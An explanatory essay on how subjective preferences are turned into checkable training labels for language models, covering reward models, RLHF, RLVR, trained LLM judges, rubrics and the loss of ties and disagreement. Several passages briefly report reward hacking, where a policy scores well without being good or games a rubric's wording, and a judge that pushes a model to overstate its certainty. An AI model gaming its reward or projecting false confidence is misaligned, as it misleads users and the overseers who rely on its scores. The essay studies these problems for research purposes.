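# What is lost when subjective preferences are turned into verifiable labels

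## Preferences, labels and rewards that can be checked

A large language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further, in a stage called post-training, to make it a useful assistant. Much of this work needs a signal that separates good outputs from bad ones. For a sum, a program can supply the signal by comparing the model's answer with the known result. A poem or a letter of condolence has no known result, so developers ask people or other models which of two versions is better. In *Lecture 8* of a course on post-training, Lambert says the field uses preferences when there is no right answer.

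Developers now also combine the two by storing a preference as if it were a known result and rewarding a model for reproducing it. How much is lost depends partly on what the stored preference contained.

### Ten people and one label

A preference label records which of two responses to a prompt an annotator judged better. The answer options limit what the annotator can record. An early version of Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, had a button for a tie, while the AI company Anthropic used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so annotators had to favor one response. Lambert notes that most developers then reduce the graded answers to pairs, with one response marked "chosen" and the other "rejected".

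Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot that her brother died last week and she cannot face the funeral. Reply A dwells on the loss and invites her to talk about him. Reply B offers brief condolences and then some practical ways to get through the day. Ten people compare the two. Five prefer A, three prefer B and two call it a tie. A developer who needs a single label uses the most common answer, "A", as the gold label, meaning the label used as the correct answer in training.

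Other groups of ten would have produced the same label:

| Prefer A – prefer B – tie | Gold label | Share choosing A, of all ten | Share choosing A, of those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–0–0 | A | 100% | 100% |
| 5–3–2 | A | 50% | 62.5% |
| 4–3–3 | A | 40% | 57% |

In the last row, six out of ten people did not choose A, but the label is the same as in the first row.

### From comparisons to scores

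To train on comparisons, developers usually turn them into scores. The standard tool is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a score $r$ and makes the chance that A wins depend only on the difference between the scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change these probabilities. The formula has no term for a tie.

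A reward model is a language model that outputs such a score for a prompt and a response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains that developers fit it by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the recorded pairs. The result depends heavily on which pairs they include. If the eight people who took a side over the two condolence replies each contribute a pair, the loss is lowest where $\sigma(r_A - r_B) = 5/8$, a lead of about 0.51 for A, so the reward model reproduces the 62.5% preference for A. If the developer includes only the gold label, the loss on that one pair keeps falling however large A's lead becomes. In practice, other training pairs and the model's finite capacity limit the lead, but the label itself does not. The Bradley–Terry model can therefore represent divided preferences, ties aside, provided that the training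 data records the division.

### RLHF and RLVR

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model to train a language model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes the recipe that became standard. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good responses, and the team trained a model to imitate these examples. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per ranking, and the team fitted a reward model to the pairs. Finally, the model under training, called the policy, wrote its own responses, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO made high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty kept the policy from drifting too far from its starting point.

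The policy optimises against the reward model's estimate, so with enough training it may find responses that score well without being good, a failure known as reward hacking. Where a program can check the answer, developers can replace the reward model with a fixed function. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for this method. For school mathematics problems, the function extracts the last number in the output and compares it with the stored answer. The policy gets 10 points for a match and nothing otherwise. The team also tried adding the reward model's scores to the verifiable reward, but the results were noisier than with the verifiable reward alone.

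*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which made RLVR widely known, trained one model with two separate kinds of reward. The developers used only rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic, citing reward hacking as the reason. For general requests they used a reward model trained on preferences, but only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because they found that longer training against it could lead to hacking. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, rather than people, judged the 66,000 pairs behind the helpfulness score. It compared each pair four times, and the team kept only pairs with a clear enough gap in the average score. Preference labels may therefore reflect a model's judgments rather than people's, and may exclude close cases.

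The algorithm in that work was Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced. PPO needs a second large model to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops it and compares the policy's outputs with one another. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ outputs, each output $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm computes an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

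Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative one less likely. In the usual verifiable setting, described in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), the reward is 1 if the output is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. If 4 of the 16 outputs in a group are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct output gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Every token in an output, including the reasoning, gets that output's advantage.

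The GRPO formula does not depend on where the rewards come from. *DeepSeekMath* used a trained reward model. The formula works the same way whether a reward of 1 means that a number matches the answer key or that a verdict matches the preference label.

### Two kinds of match

The second kind of reward is used to train LLM judges. A judge is a language model that reads a prompt and two responses, usually writes out some reasoning, and ends with a verdict such as "A is better". *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) established the practice. It reported that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. Those early judges were only prompted, but developers now train models specifically to judge. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong,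 Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the dominant approach as reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the gold label and 0 otherwise.

A computer checks an answer against a stored preference in the same way it marks a sum. The comparison is deterministic, but the stored preference is still the subjective judgment of whoever wrote down "A". *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, credits RLVR with eliminating the subjectivity of RLHF because a deterministic check replaces human preferences. That is right when the check runs a program against its tests or compares a number with a correct answer, but not when the stored answer is itself a preference.

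Errors in mathematical labels can be found and corrected by redoing the mathematics. *DeepSeekMath* warns that roughly 20% of the annotations in a carefully annotated dataset of mathematical reasoning were wrong. A false step stays false however many annotators accept it, so comparing an answer with a correct key tests whether the answer is right. The condolence replies can't be checked this way. Another ten people might have split three to five, and the gold label would have been "B" without anyone having made a mistake. Matching the gold label therefore tests agreement with a recorded opinion. A judge that answers "B" earns zero, just as it would if it got a sum wrong, although three of the original ten people would have said the same.

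Some preference labels rest on facts. If a user asks for a description of the ocean in lowercase letters only, and one response has capitals, a program can produce the correct label. An annotator can also misread a reply or miss a factual error in it, and then the label is mistaken. Hong and colleagues distinguish objective from subjective judging tasks. In objective tasks, such as mathematics and coding, the deciding criterion is clear and the judge only has to apply it rigorously. In subjective tasks, the verdict can depend on which criteria the judge picks and how it weighs them. For the grieving woman, warmth and practical use favor different replies, and the reward of 1 or 0 doesn't record which one swayed the annotators.

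### Three numbers that are easily confused

Percentages attached to a preference can mean quite different things.

*Preference share* is the fraction of people in a population who prefer a given response. For reply A it is 50%, or 62.5% if we exclude the two people who saw a tie. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) use a share of this kind as the prediction target in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* They write $p$ for the fraction of annotators who give an item a certain label, and measure disagreement by the variance $p(1-p)$, which peaks at $p = 0.5$. In the condolence example, if the label is whether a person chose A, then $p = 0.5$ and disagreement is at its maximum. They compute the majority label separately because a model may predict it well but predict the share badly.

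*Preference strength* is how much better one person finds the preferred response. The five who chose A may have found it slightly kinder, while the three who chose B may have found A intrusive and upsetting. Counting votes does not capture this difference. Graded scales capture some of it, and Meta used them to train Llama 2, requiring a larger score difference where annotators had reported a larger gap in quality. Lambert reports that Meta dropped this method for Llama 3 after the benefit shrank with scale, and that it is still common practice to reduce each comparison to a chosen and a rejected response.

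When a Bradley–Terry model is fitted to many people's choices, the gap between two scores reflects the share of people who pick each option, though it is easily mistaken for how strongly they prefer it. A four-point lead for A means that about 98 in 100 people pick A, perhaps all with only a slight preference. If half the people passionately prefer A and half passionately prefer B, the gap is zero.

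*Verdict confidence* is the probability a judge gives that its verdict matches the gold label. Suppose a judge predicts the 5–3–2 split exactly and knows that the developer will store the most common answer as the label. It should then say "A" with 100% confidence, even though only 50% of the ten people chose A. Both figures can be correct because verdict confidence is about which label is stored, not how many people chose it.

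Share and confidence coincide in one case, when the developer draws one of the ten people at random and stores that person's answer, ties included. A judge given the split can then do no better than to report 50% confidence in "A". What a well-founded confidence means therefore depends on how the label was produced, and a dataset that stores only "A" doesn't record that.

### Scoring a stated probability

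A judge is calibrated if its verdicts match the gold label as often as its stated confidence implies. For example, 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence should match. If the judge is right less often than it states, it is overconfident. Calibration can only be measured over many verdicts, because a single verdict can't show how often the judge is right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the shortfall. An evaluator groups verdicts by similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If a judge gives 100 verdicts at 80% confidence and gets 70 right, and gives another 100 at 60% and gets 60 right, the gaps are 10 points and 0, and the ECE is 5 points. A low ECE does not make a judge useful. A judge that reports 65% confidence in every verdict and is right 65% of the time has an ECE of zero,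 but its confidence doesn't help identify which verdicts are more likely to be wrong.

A proper scoring rule scores probability forecasts so that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. The best-known example is the Brier score. For a forecast $p$ of an event, it is $(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower is better. If the true probability is $q$, the expected score is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which is smallest at $p=q$. With $q = 0.625$, the expected score is 0.234 for a forecast of 62.5% and 0.375 for a forecast of 100%. A plain right-or-wrong reward does not depend on $p$. The choice of event matters as much as the choice of rule. The best forecast for the condolence replies is 100% if it is scored against the single gold label "A", but 62.5% if it is scored against the choices of the eight people who took a side.

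## How a preference becomes an answer that can be checked

To reward a judge automatically, a developer needs pairs of responses with the winner already recorded. People can pick the winner, as the ten readers of the condolence replies did, or the developer can generate the two responses so that one should be worse. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, uses the second method to train a family of judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. They were trained with reinforcement learning on both mathematics and ordinary chat.

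### Pairs with a winner known in advance

J1's training data contains 22,000 pairs of responses. About 5,000 pairs are based on MATH, a set of mathematics problems with known answers, and the worse response in each is a model's solution that reached a wrong answer. The other 17,000 are based on WildChat, a collection of messages that real users sent to a chatbot. Most of these messages have no answer key, so the team reused a method from earlier work in which a language model writes a distorted version of the user's instruction and answers it. The team then labels that answer as the worse response to the original instruction, and an answer to the original instruction as the better one.

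The model might turn the message from the woman whose brother has died into one from a woman who is nervous about speaking at her brother's wedding. Advice on wedding speeches is no use to the grieving woman, and nearly everyone would choose the other reply. But a milder distortion could produce a request for practical tips on getting through a funeral, and the answer to that might look much like reply B, which three of the ten readers preferred. The pair would still carry the label "A is better".

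Such data contains no human disagreement because people don't vote on which response is better. The subjective decision is now built into the method, as the assumption that a response to the original instruction is better than a response to a distorted one. This is sensible on average, but every label is equally firm, whether the distortion was large or small. Training on this data mostly teaches a judge to notice whether a response addresses the request, which is a different skill from choosing between two responses that both do.

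The labels in *OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rest on the assumption that an answer written with a source document is better than one written without it. A model wrote a question from a document, then answered it once with the document and once without. This produced more than 27,000 training pairs with no human annotation. The paper uses these pairs to train a judge that can look up evidence with external tools before it decides. The judge gets its main reward when its final choice exactly matches the label, and it gets a bonus for suitable tool use only if that choice matches.

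For questions about medicine or science, an answer written from the source is probably more accurate, so the label has a factual basis. The scores show how much a judge can also learn about the way the pairs were made. The 7-billion-parameter version reached 91.3% accuracy on test pairs made the same way as the training pairs, but only 79.4% and 77.7% on two outside benchmarks. Some of that gap may come from the subject matter, since the tools help most with factual questions.

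### A reward for the right letter

Once a pair has a stored winner, the developer can use the reward of 1 for a matching verdict and 0 for any other. In the notation of Hong and colleagues, it is

$$R = \mathbf{1}[c = c^\star]$$

where $c$ is the judge's verdict and $c^\star$ is the gold label. The J1 team used this reward with GRPO. They also tried subtracting points for wrong verdicts and adding points for correct formatting, and neither change brought a consistent improvement.

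The formula leaves out the judge's confidence, which a later section covers, and the size of the difference between the responses. The second omission is easy to see in another version of J1, a "pointwise" judge that reads one response at a time and scores it from 0 to 10. Training still uses pairs, and the judge gets a reward of 1 if it gave the gold winner the higher score. The scores look like measures of preference strength, but the reward depends only on their order, so scores of 9 and 2 get the same reward as scores of 6 and 5.

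The label also leaves out the annotator's reasons. Annotators often write a sentence or two on why they chose a response, but Hong and colleagues point out that the reward doesn't use these explanations. The judge learns which criteria to apply only from whether its verdicts match the annotator's. If the annotator picked A because it was kinder and the judge picks A because it is shorter, the judge still gets the full reward.

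Hong and colleagues used the annotators' explanations by running the same model in two roles. The "student" receives the prompt and the two responses. The "teacher" also receives the annotator's explanation, and training moves the student's word-by-word predictions towards the teacher's. In a sample of the judge's reasoning, passages naming and defining its criteria made up 16.7% of the words and word fragments but 44.4% of the total difference between student and teacher. So the explanations had a disproportionate effect on the judge's criteria. Judges trained this way beat judges trained on the plain reward by 2 to 9 percentage points on subjective categories, while the plain reward remained competitive on objective ones. This is direct evidence that the single-letter label omits useful information, at least where annotators wrote down their reasons.

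### What J1 got better at

Whitehouse and colleagues tested J1 on the Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) benchmark, which has two parts. PPE Correctness has 12,700 pairs of responses to tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, science questions and code. PPE Preference has 10,200 pairs that visitors to Chatbot Arena voted on. Guessing would score about 50% on either part.

| Judge | PPE Correctness | PPE Preference |
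|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| J1-8B | 59.2 | 60.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, before training | 65.7 | 65.9 |
| J1-70B | 72.9 | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek-BTRM-27B | 66.7 | 68.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.5 | 68.0 |

The small model improved by about the same amount on both parts, 4.5 and 3.9 points. The large model improved by 7.2 points on correctness and 0.4 on human choices. With 10,200 pairs, the standard error of a single score near 66% is about half a point, so the 0.4-point gain may be due to chance.

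One explanation is that the small model, which was not far above chance, had basic skills to learn, and more careful comparison would help it with any kind of pair. The 70-billion-parameter model could probably already tell whether a response addressed the request. It still gained rigor in checking answers, which helps when one answer is right but does little to predict which of two decent answers a stranger will like.

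People disagree, so no judge can match every vote. On the condolence replies, even a perfect judge that always picks "A" would agree with only five of the eight people who took a side. Scores on PPE Preference may be bunched in the mid-to-high 60s simply because they are close to the highest score possible. But the table suggests that J1-70B had not reached that limit. DeepSeek-BTRM-27B, a Bradley–Terry reward model that outputs a score with no written reasoning, is less than half the size of J1-70B and got 68.3.

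That model was trained on 237,000 preference pairs, more than ten times as many as J1, and started from a different base model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of synthetic labels. It does show that a model can predict human choices without writing out its reasoning. DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a judge of the same size that writes out its reasoning, scored 64.7 on PPE Preference, and 67.2 when it combined 32 attempts.

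Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that J1 outperforms the much larger DeepSeek-R1 on tasks that can't be verified. J1 does score higher in the difficult-chat and safety categories of RewardBench, another benchmark for judges, but R1 is ahead by 1.7 points on the human votes in PPE Preference.

### Why convert at all

Besides the modest gain on human choices, the case for conversion rests on reinforcement learning, which lets a judge try many lines of reasoning and keep the ones that lead to the right verdict. Comparing J1 with an earlier judge, EvalPlanner, is a fairly clean test of whether this helps, because both used the same 22,000 pairs and the same base models. EvalPlanner learned from a fixed set of better and worse judgments, while J1 learned from fresh attempts during training. Across both parts of PPE, EvalPlanner scored 54.1% at the smaller size and 67.9% at the larger one, and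 J1 scored 59.8% and 69.6%. J1 also learned to list criteria, write its own reference answer, compare the responses with it and check its initial judgment, although no one had labeled any of these steps.

Conversion also lets developers train against position bias, the tendency of a judge to change its verdict when the two responses swap places. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs, the untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama model had an accuracy of 67.4% with the responses in one order and 42.3% in the other. Position bias is easy to penalise when the winner is stored, because the right response stays the same when the order changes. The J1 team put both orders of every pair in the same training batch. In one variant they added a consistency reward, which gives 1 only if the judge picks the right response in both orders.

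On PPE Correctness, the untrained model changed its choice in 44.1% of pairs when the order of the responses changed. Training on both orders reduced this to 36.8%, and the consistency reward reduced it to 28.7%. The share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose from 30.2% to 39.1% with training on both orders, and to 43.9% with the consistency reward. Accuracy in a single order was slightly lower with the consistency reward (58.4% against 59.2%), and the main J1 results come from models trained without it. The pointwise judge sees only one response at a time, so order can't affect its scores. At the small size, it ranked 53.8% of pairs correctly and gave both responses the same score in 9.4%.

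But a judge can give consistent verdicts without a good basis for them. Suppose it can't tell which of two responses is better. If it guesses independently each time, it will be right in both orders one time in four, so the consistency reward averages 0.25. If it instead relies on an irrelevant feature, such as which response has more headings, and picks the same response both times, the reward averages 0.5. The reward therefore favors firm choices even when the judge has no basis for one. By discouraging verdicts that change with the order, it also removes a possible sign that the two responses are close.

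The third attraction is cost. Human comparisons are expensive to collect, while a recipe can produce more pairs on demand. J1's pairs needed no human preference labels, and neither did those of Hu and colleagues. But a developer who saves money by not asking people also doesn't find out whether they disagree.

### Multiple-choice questions for the policy

J1 trains a judge, which a developer can then use to train another model. In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025), Zhang, Ding and colleagues at Baidu instead trained the policy itself to pick the better of two responses, hoping that it would then write better ones.

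The questions came from about 20,000 prompts in existing preference datasets, each with a chosen and a rejected response. The two responses were shuffled and labeled A and B, and the model was asked which was better. A program read the letter from the model's output and scored it 1 if it matched the chosen response and 0 if it matched the rejected one. Questions that the model already answered correctly more than 85% of the time were removed.

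When the model was trained only on these multiple-choice questions, which need just a letter for an answer, its responses stayed far shorter than in ordinary RLHF. The team therefore added some RLHF, with a weight of 0.1 in the training objective. For this part, the model wrote full responses to ordinary prompts (5% of one of the team's prompt collections), and a conventional reward model scored them. The method therefore still uses a reward model, but relies on it less.

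The team compared the result with full RLHF on seven benchmarks of chat, creative writing and instruction following, using the same number of training samples and the same amount of computation. The average score of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model rose from 37.47 to 40.76, a gain of 3.29 points. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model gained 2.30 points. A model that had not learned to reason at length gained only 0.50 points and did better than RLHF on four of the seven benchmarks, which suggests that the benefit depends on the model already being able to reason through a comparison.

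The averages mix different scales, and for the 14-billion-parameter model almost half of the total gain comes from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, where the score rose from 28.78 to 39.41. Language models grade most of these benchmarks, so the gains show that other models rate the policy's responses more highly, but human readers may not agree.

The preference pairs alone don't explain why the new method beat the RLHF baseline, which didn't use them. Zhang and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter model on the same pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. DPO reached only 33.77, compared with 32.66 with no further training. The test isn't quite even, because the DPO model didn't get the additional RLHF, but it supports the idea that a model learns more from reasoning about a comparison than from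 copying the preferred response.

Zhang and colleagues describe correctness as well defined within the multiple-choice question, even when the original prompt has no single right answer. But the answer marked correct still depends on a subjective choice by whoever compared the responses in the original datasets, and the conversion leaves out the circumstances in which they made that choice. They acknowledge in the paper's impact statement that the choice of options can introduce cultural, social or personal bias.

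### Grading against a reference answer

Another method keeps the answer key but uses a language model instead of a rule-based program to check responses against it. Simple rules can't check the answers to many exam questions, because a correct response may use different words from the key. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that rules could verify only 60.3% of the mathematics problems in their exam data, and 45.4% of the questions across many subjects. They gave a language model the question, an expert's reference answer and the end of the policy's response, and told it to output 1 if the response matched the reference and 0 otherwise.

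Different graders mostly gave the same marks. The team measured agreement between two models with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was above 0.86 for mathematics and above 0.88 for college questions from fields including medicine, law, economics and psychology. The choice of grader still affected training. In mathematics, training with a 72-billion-parameter grader led to 62.7% accuracy, compared with 58.8% for an untrained 7-billion-parameter grader. The team then trained a small grader on 160,000 marks from the large one.

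High agreement between graders means that they read the reference answer in the same way, but it can't show that the reference is the only good answer. This hardly matters for a chemistry question. In management or psychology, an expert may have written down one defensible view, and every grader will give 0 to a policy that gives another. Whoever writes the reference then makes the subjective decision, instead of the graders. For example, if a reference condolence letter dwelt on the dead brother, graders could agree perfectly that a letter of practical advice doesn't match it.

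Su and colleagues also tried a soft reward, which uses the probability that the grader assigns to its mark. A reward of 0.7 means that the grader assigns a 70% probability to "matches the reference". This differs from a soft label, which would record, for example, that 70% of experts accepted the answer. This data can't provide such a label because there is only one reference to consult.

### Many small questions

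A rubric divides one large judgment into a list of smaller ones. In *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, each task has 15 criteria, of which five are mandatory, five good to have and five ideal. A language model receives the response with one criterion at a time and returns pass or fail. It doesn't receive the other criteria, so it can't pass a response on one criterion for meeting another. A formula then combines the 15 results into a score.

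The same score can serve as a reward in training. In the training runs of *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), one language model writes a rubric for each prompt, and the rubric stays fixed during training. The model being trained writes eight responses per prompt, and another language model marks each response against each criterion. Unlike a judgment about which of two responses is better, this reward needs only one response and can take values between 0 and 1.

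Judges agree more on questions whose answers they can observe. *LH-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents that turn visual designs into code, compared two rubrics. A language model wrote the first, which had eight criteria for detailed steps of the work and general labels from "inadequate" to "expert". Domain experts wrote the second, which had four criteria and boundaries that a judge could check in the record of the agent's work, such as whether the agent had created a certain file before it started on the components. Average kappa between judges was 0.46 with the first rubric and 0.60 with the second. The rubrics differed in several ways, so the observable boundaries may not explain the whole increase.

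But a list of uncontroversial checks can still hide a controversial choice. Let $c_k$ be 1 if a response meets criterion $k$ and 0 if not, and let $w_k$ be the weight of that criterion. A simple rubric score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose the rubric for replies to the grieving woman has three criteria: the reply expresses sympathy, invites her to talk about her brother, and suggests a practical step. Reply A meets the first two, and reply B meets the first and third. All ten readers could agree on these marks. With weights of 1, 2 and 1, A scores 0.75 and B scores 0.5. With weights of 1, 1 and 2, the scores are reversed, and with equal weights the replies tie. The readers disagreed about what matters most to someone in grief, and whoever sets the weights decides this for them, even by making the weights equal.

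The choice of criteria has the same effect, because a quality that is absent from the list has a weight of zero. A policy may also learn to satisfy the wording of a criterion without doing what its author wanted. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) addresses both problems by adding criteria during training. A language model compares two responses scored with the current rubric, looks for signs of gaming and for differences that the rubric does not capture, and proposes new criteria. Pairwise preference is thus again a source of rubrics, though a model now makes the comparisons.

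A developer can read a rubric's criteria, argue about them and change the weights, whereas a pair labeled "A" doesn't show why A won. Keeping several sets of weights could in principle preserve the ten readers' disagreement, but a single total can reflect only one set.

### What laboratories have adopted

DeepSeek-V3, which judged the preference pairs for DeepSeek-R1, also judged open-ended answers during its own training, according to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Taking the majority of six judgments raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 87.0% to 89.6%, and the developers also used voting in training. A majority vote produces a single result even when the judgments split four to two.

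For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces reward models that output only a score with a generative reward model, the developers' term for a judge that writes out its reasoning. The developers built training data guided by rubrics and used the same network as both policy and judge, applying reinforcement learning to its judging as well as its writing. They say a small, diverse set of human annotations was enough because the model generalises from its own reasoning. With few annotations, the subjective decisions depend more on the rubrics and on the standards the model already had.

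*Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives the fullest account of how such a judge works. For creative writing and open-ended questions, the model writes several responses and ranks them by comparing them in pairs. It first learned to judge from a mixture of public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, the developers kept updating the judge on tasks with verifiable answers, expecting the improvement to carry over to subjective tasks. J1-70B's results cast some doubt on this, because it got much better at judging correctness but barely better at matching human choices. Kimi K2's judge, however, had preference data to start from.

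Three kinds of rubric guide the comparisons. Core rubrics cover clarity, conversational engagement and an objective tone. Prescriptive rubrics forbid certain habits, such as opening with praise for the user's question. Human annotators wrote the third kind for particular types of instruction. The model may weigh most of these rubrics against its own prior judgment, so a reader couldn't tell how much each one counted, even with the full list.

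A rubric can settle a matter of taste for every user at once. Under the published wording, for example, a response should give one clear answer when the user expects a choice. The developers acknowledge that because their rules penalize hedging and disclaimers, the judge may favor confident responses even when the question is ambiguous or subjective. They write that the model may sometimes overstate its certainty as a result.

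A later Moonshot model, introduced in *Kimi K3* (2026), also uses binary comparisons. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) describes the model's judge as an agent that writes a rubric and then ranks the candidate responses in a tournament, one pair at a time. The judge combines two of the methods above, using the rubric to set the criteria and each comparison to pick a winner.

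The developers of Qwen3 and GLM-5 also use criteria of this kind, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026). For chat and role-play, GLM-5's criteria include expressiveness, creativity and consistency over long dialogues. According to the survey, developers often document these practices only partly, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell who chose the criteria or how often the judges agree with people. Agnihotri and Kapoor, who propose a calibrated alternative, note that none of the reports on DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 states whether the judge's scores are calibrated.

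## Ties and forced choices

Two of the ten people who compared the condolence replies called them a tie, but the developer stored only "A" and lost their answers. If the only labels are "A" and "B", a developer can drop ties, label them by some arbitrary rule, or not let annotators choose a tie at all.

### Three ways to lose a tie

Many developers leave ties out of preference training. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, note that Meta discarded pairs of similar responses when it trained Llama 3 with DPO. The Qwen2 developers had a reward model pick the most and least preferred of several responses, which leaves out the close pairs. Hong and colleagues mention that a judge could also answer "tie" or "unknown", but they allowed only A and B, and removed every pair with an overall preference of zero from their training data.

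Every zero that Hong and colleagues removed as a tie was a two-to-one split among annotators, none of whom had called the responses equal. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the NVIDIA team collected the data. Annotators scored each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero on the scale. The team kept the three scores that agreed best, discarded the pair if even these differed by more than two points, and rounded the average. An overall zero was therefore possible only when two annotators slightly preferred one response and the third slightly preferred the other.

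Other datasets record a preference even when the responses tied. GPT-4 scored the responses in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, and a later version turned the scores into pairs of chosen and rejected responses. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports many ties in common preference datasets, including an UltraFeedback pair that answers a question about Ninette de Valois, the founder of the Royal Ballet. Both answers are right and scored 8.5, but the data marks one as preferred.

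When annotators have to choose between two replies, the labels don't record which choices were ties. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) gives an example from Anthropic's preference data. A user wants help with an outdoor running routine. One reply asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program. Ten reward models trained on the dataset gave the chosen reply an average lead of 0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.22. The annotator may well have picked at random, but the dataset records the choice in the same way as a clear preference.

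### How common ties are

People often report a tie when they have the option. The figures below come from counts in *DIAL* (2026), a study of bias in LLM judges.

| Human judgments | Number | Tie | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 7,738 | 10.5% | 19.3% |
| MT-Bench | 1,199 | 29.8% | none recorded |
| PandaLM | 945 | 10.9% | none recorded |

Ties are more common between evenly matched models. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined pairs of models that had met often on Chatbot Arena. The median tie rate was 11.4% across all these pairs, but 21.1% where the two models won about equally often. Dropping ties removes a larger share of the judgments from close contests and makes the differences between models look larger than they are.

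A vote for Chatbot Arena's fourth button, "both are bad", is a complaint about quality, and it doesn't tell a developer whether one bad response is better than the other. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied about 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed. On average, 17.1% of the votes were "both are bad", and this share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month while the share of ties stayed flat. *CoArena* (2026), a system for comparing AI agents, stores this answer under its own label but counts it in the ratings as a tie, or half a win for each side. *DIAL* left both kinds of answer out of its main analysis, and its conclusions were much the same when it counted ties as half wins. The treatment of ties may therefore not matter much for ranking whole models, but training a judge to recognize when two responses are close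 requires the ties themselves.

### What people mean by a tie

An annotator who presses "tie" may mean at least four things. The responses may be equally good, like two correct answers to a simple question. The annotator may have no opinion because the responses differ only in ways they don't care about. They may know too little to judge. For example, someone with no medical training may call two explanations of a drug interaction a tie although one is dangerously wrong. Or the annotator may understand both responses but be unable to rank them because each is good in a different way. The two readers who saw a tie between the condolence replies may have found A warmer and B more useful, without being able to weigh warmth against usefulness.

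These call for different responses from the developer. If two answers are equally good, a reward model should give them equal scores. If the annotator couldn't judge, the developer should ask someone who can. But a single tie button records all four in the same way, and a forced choice doesn't record them at all. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) calls current alignment procedure flawed from the start because the usual way of collecting preference data doesn't let people report that two options are incomparable. This criticism is too strong for datasets with a tie button, though even there an annotator who finds the responses incomparable has to give the same answer as one who finds them equal.

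### Two goods that cannot be ranked

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the fourth case is real. The main argument for it, which the philosopher Ruth Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls the small-improvement argument, runs as follows:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good either, because anything better than A would then also be better than B.

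Chang's example is a choice between careers in corporate law and philosophy. Suppose neither is better. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary improves the legal career but doesn't seem to make it better than the philosophical one. Similarly, if someone fixed a clumsy phrase in condolence reply A, a reader could agree that the new version was better than the old one and still be unable to rank it above reply B.

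A reward model can't represent a rater who prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them, because it gives each response a single number. If A and B have equal scores and A+ scores higher than A, then A+ also scores higher than B. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that using a range of values instead of a single number wouldn't capture the relation she calls parity either.

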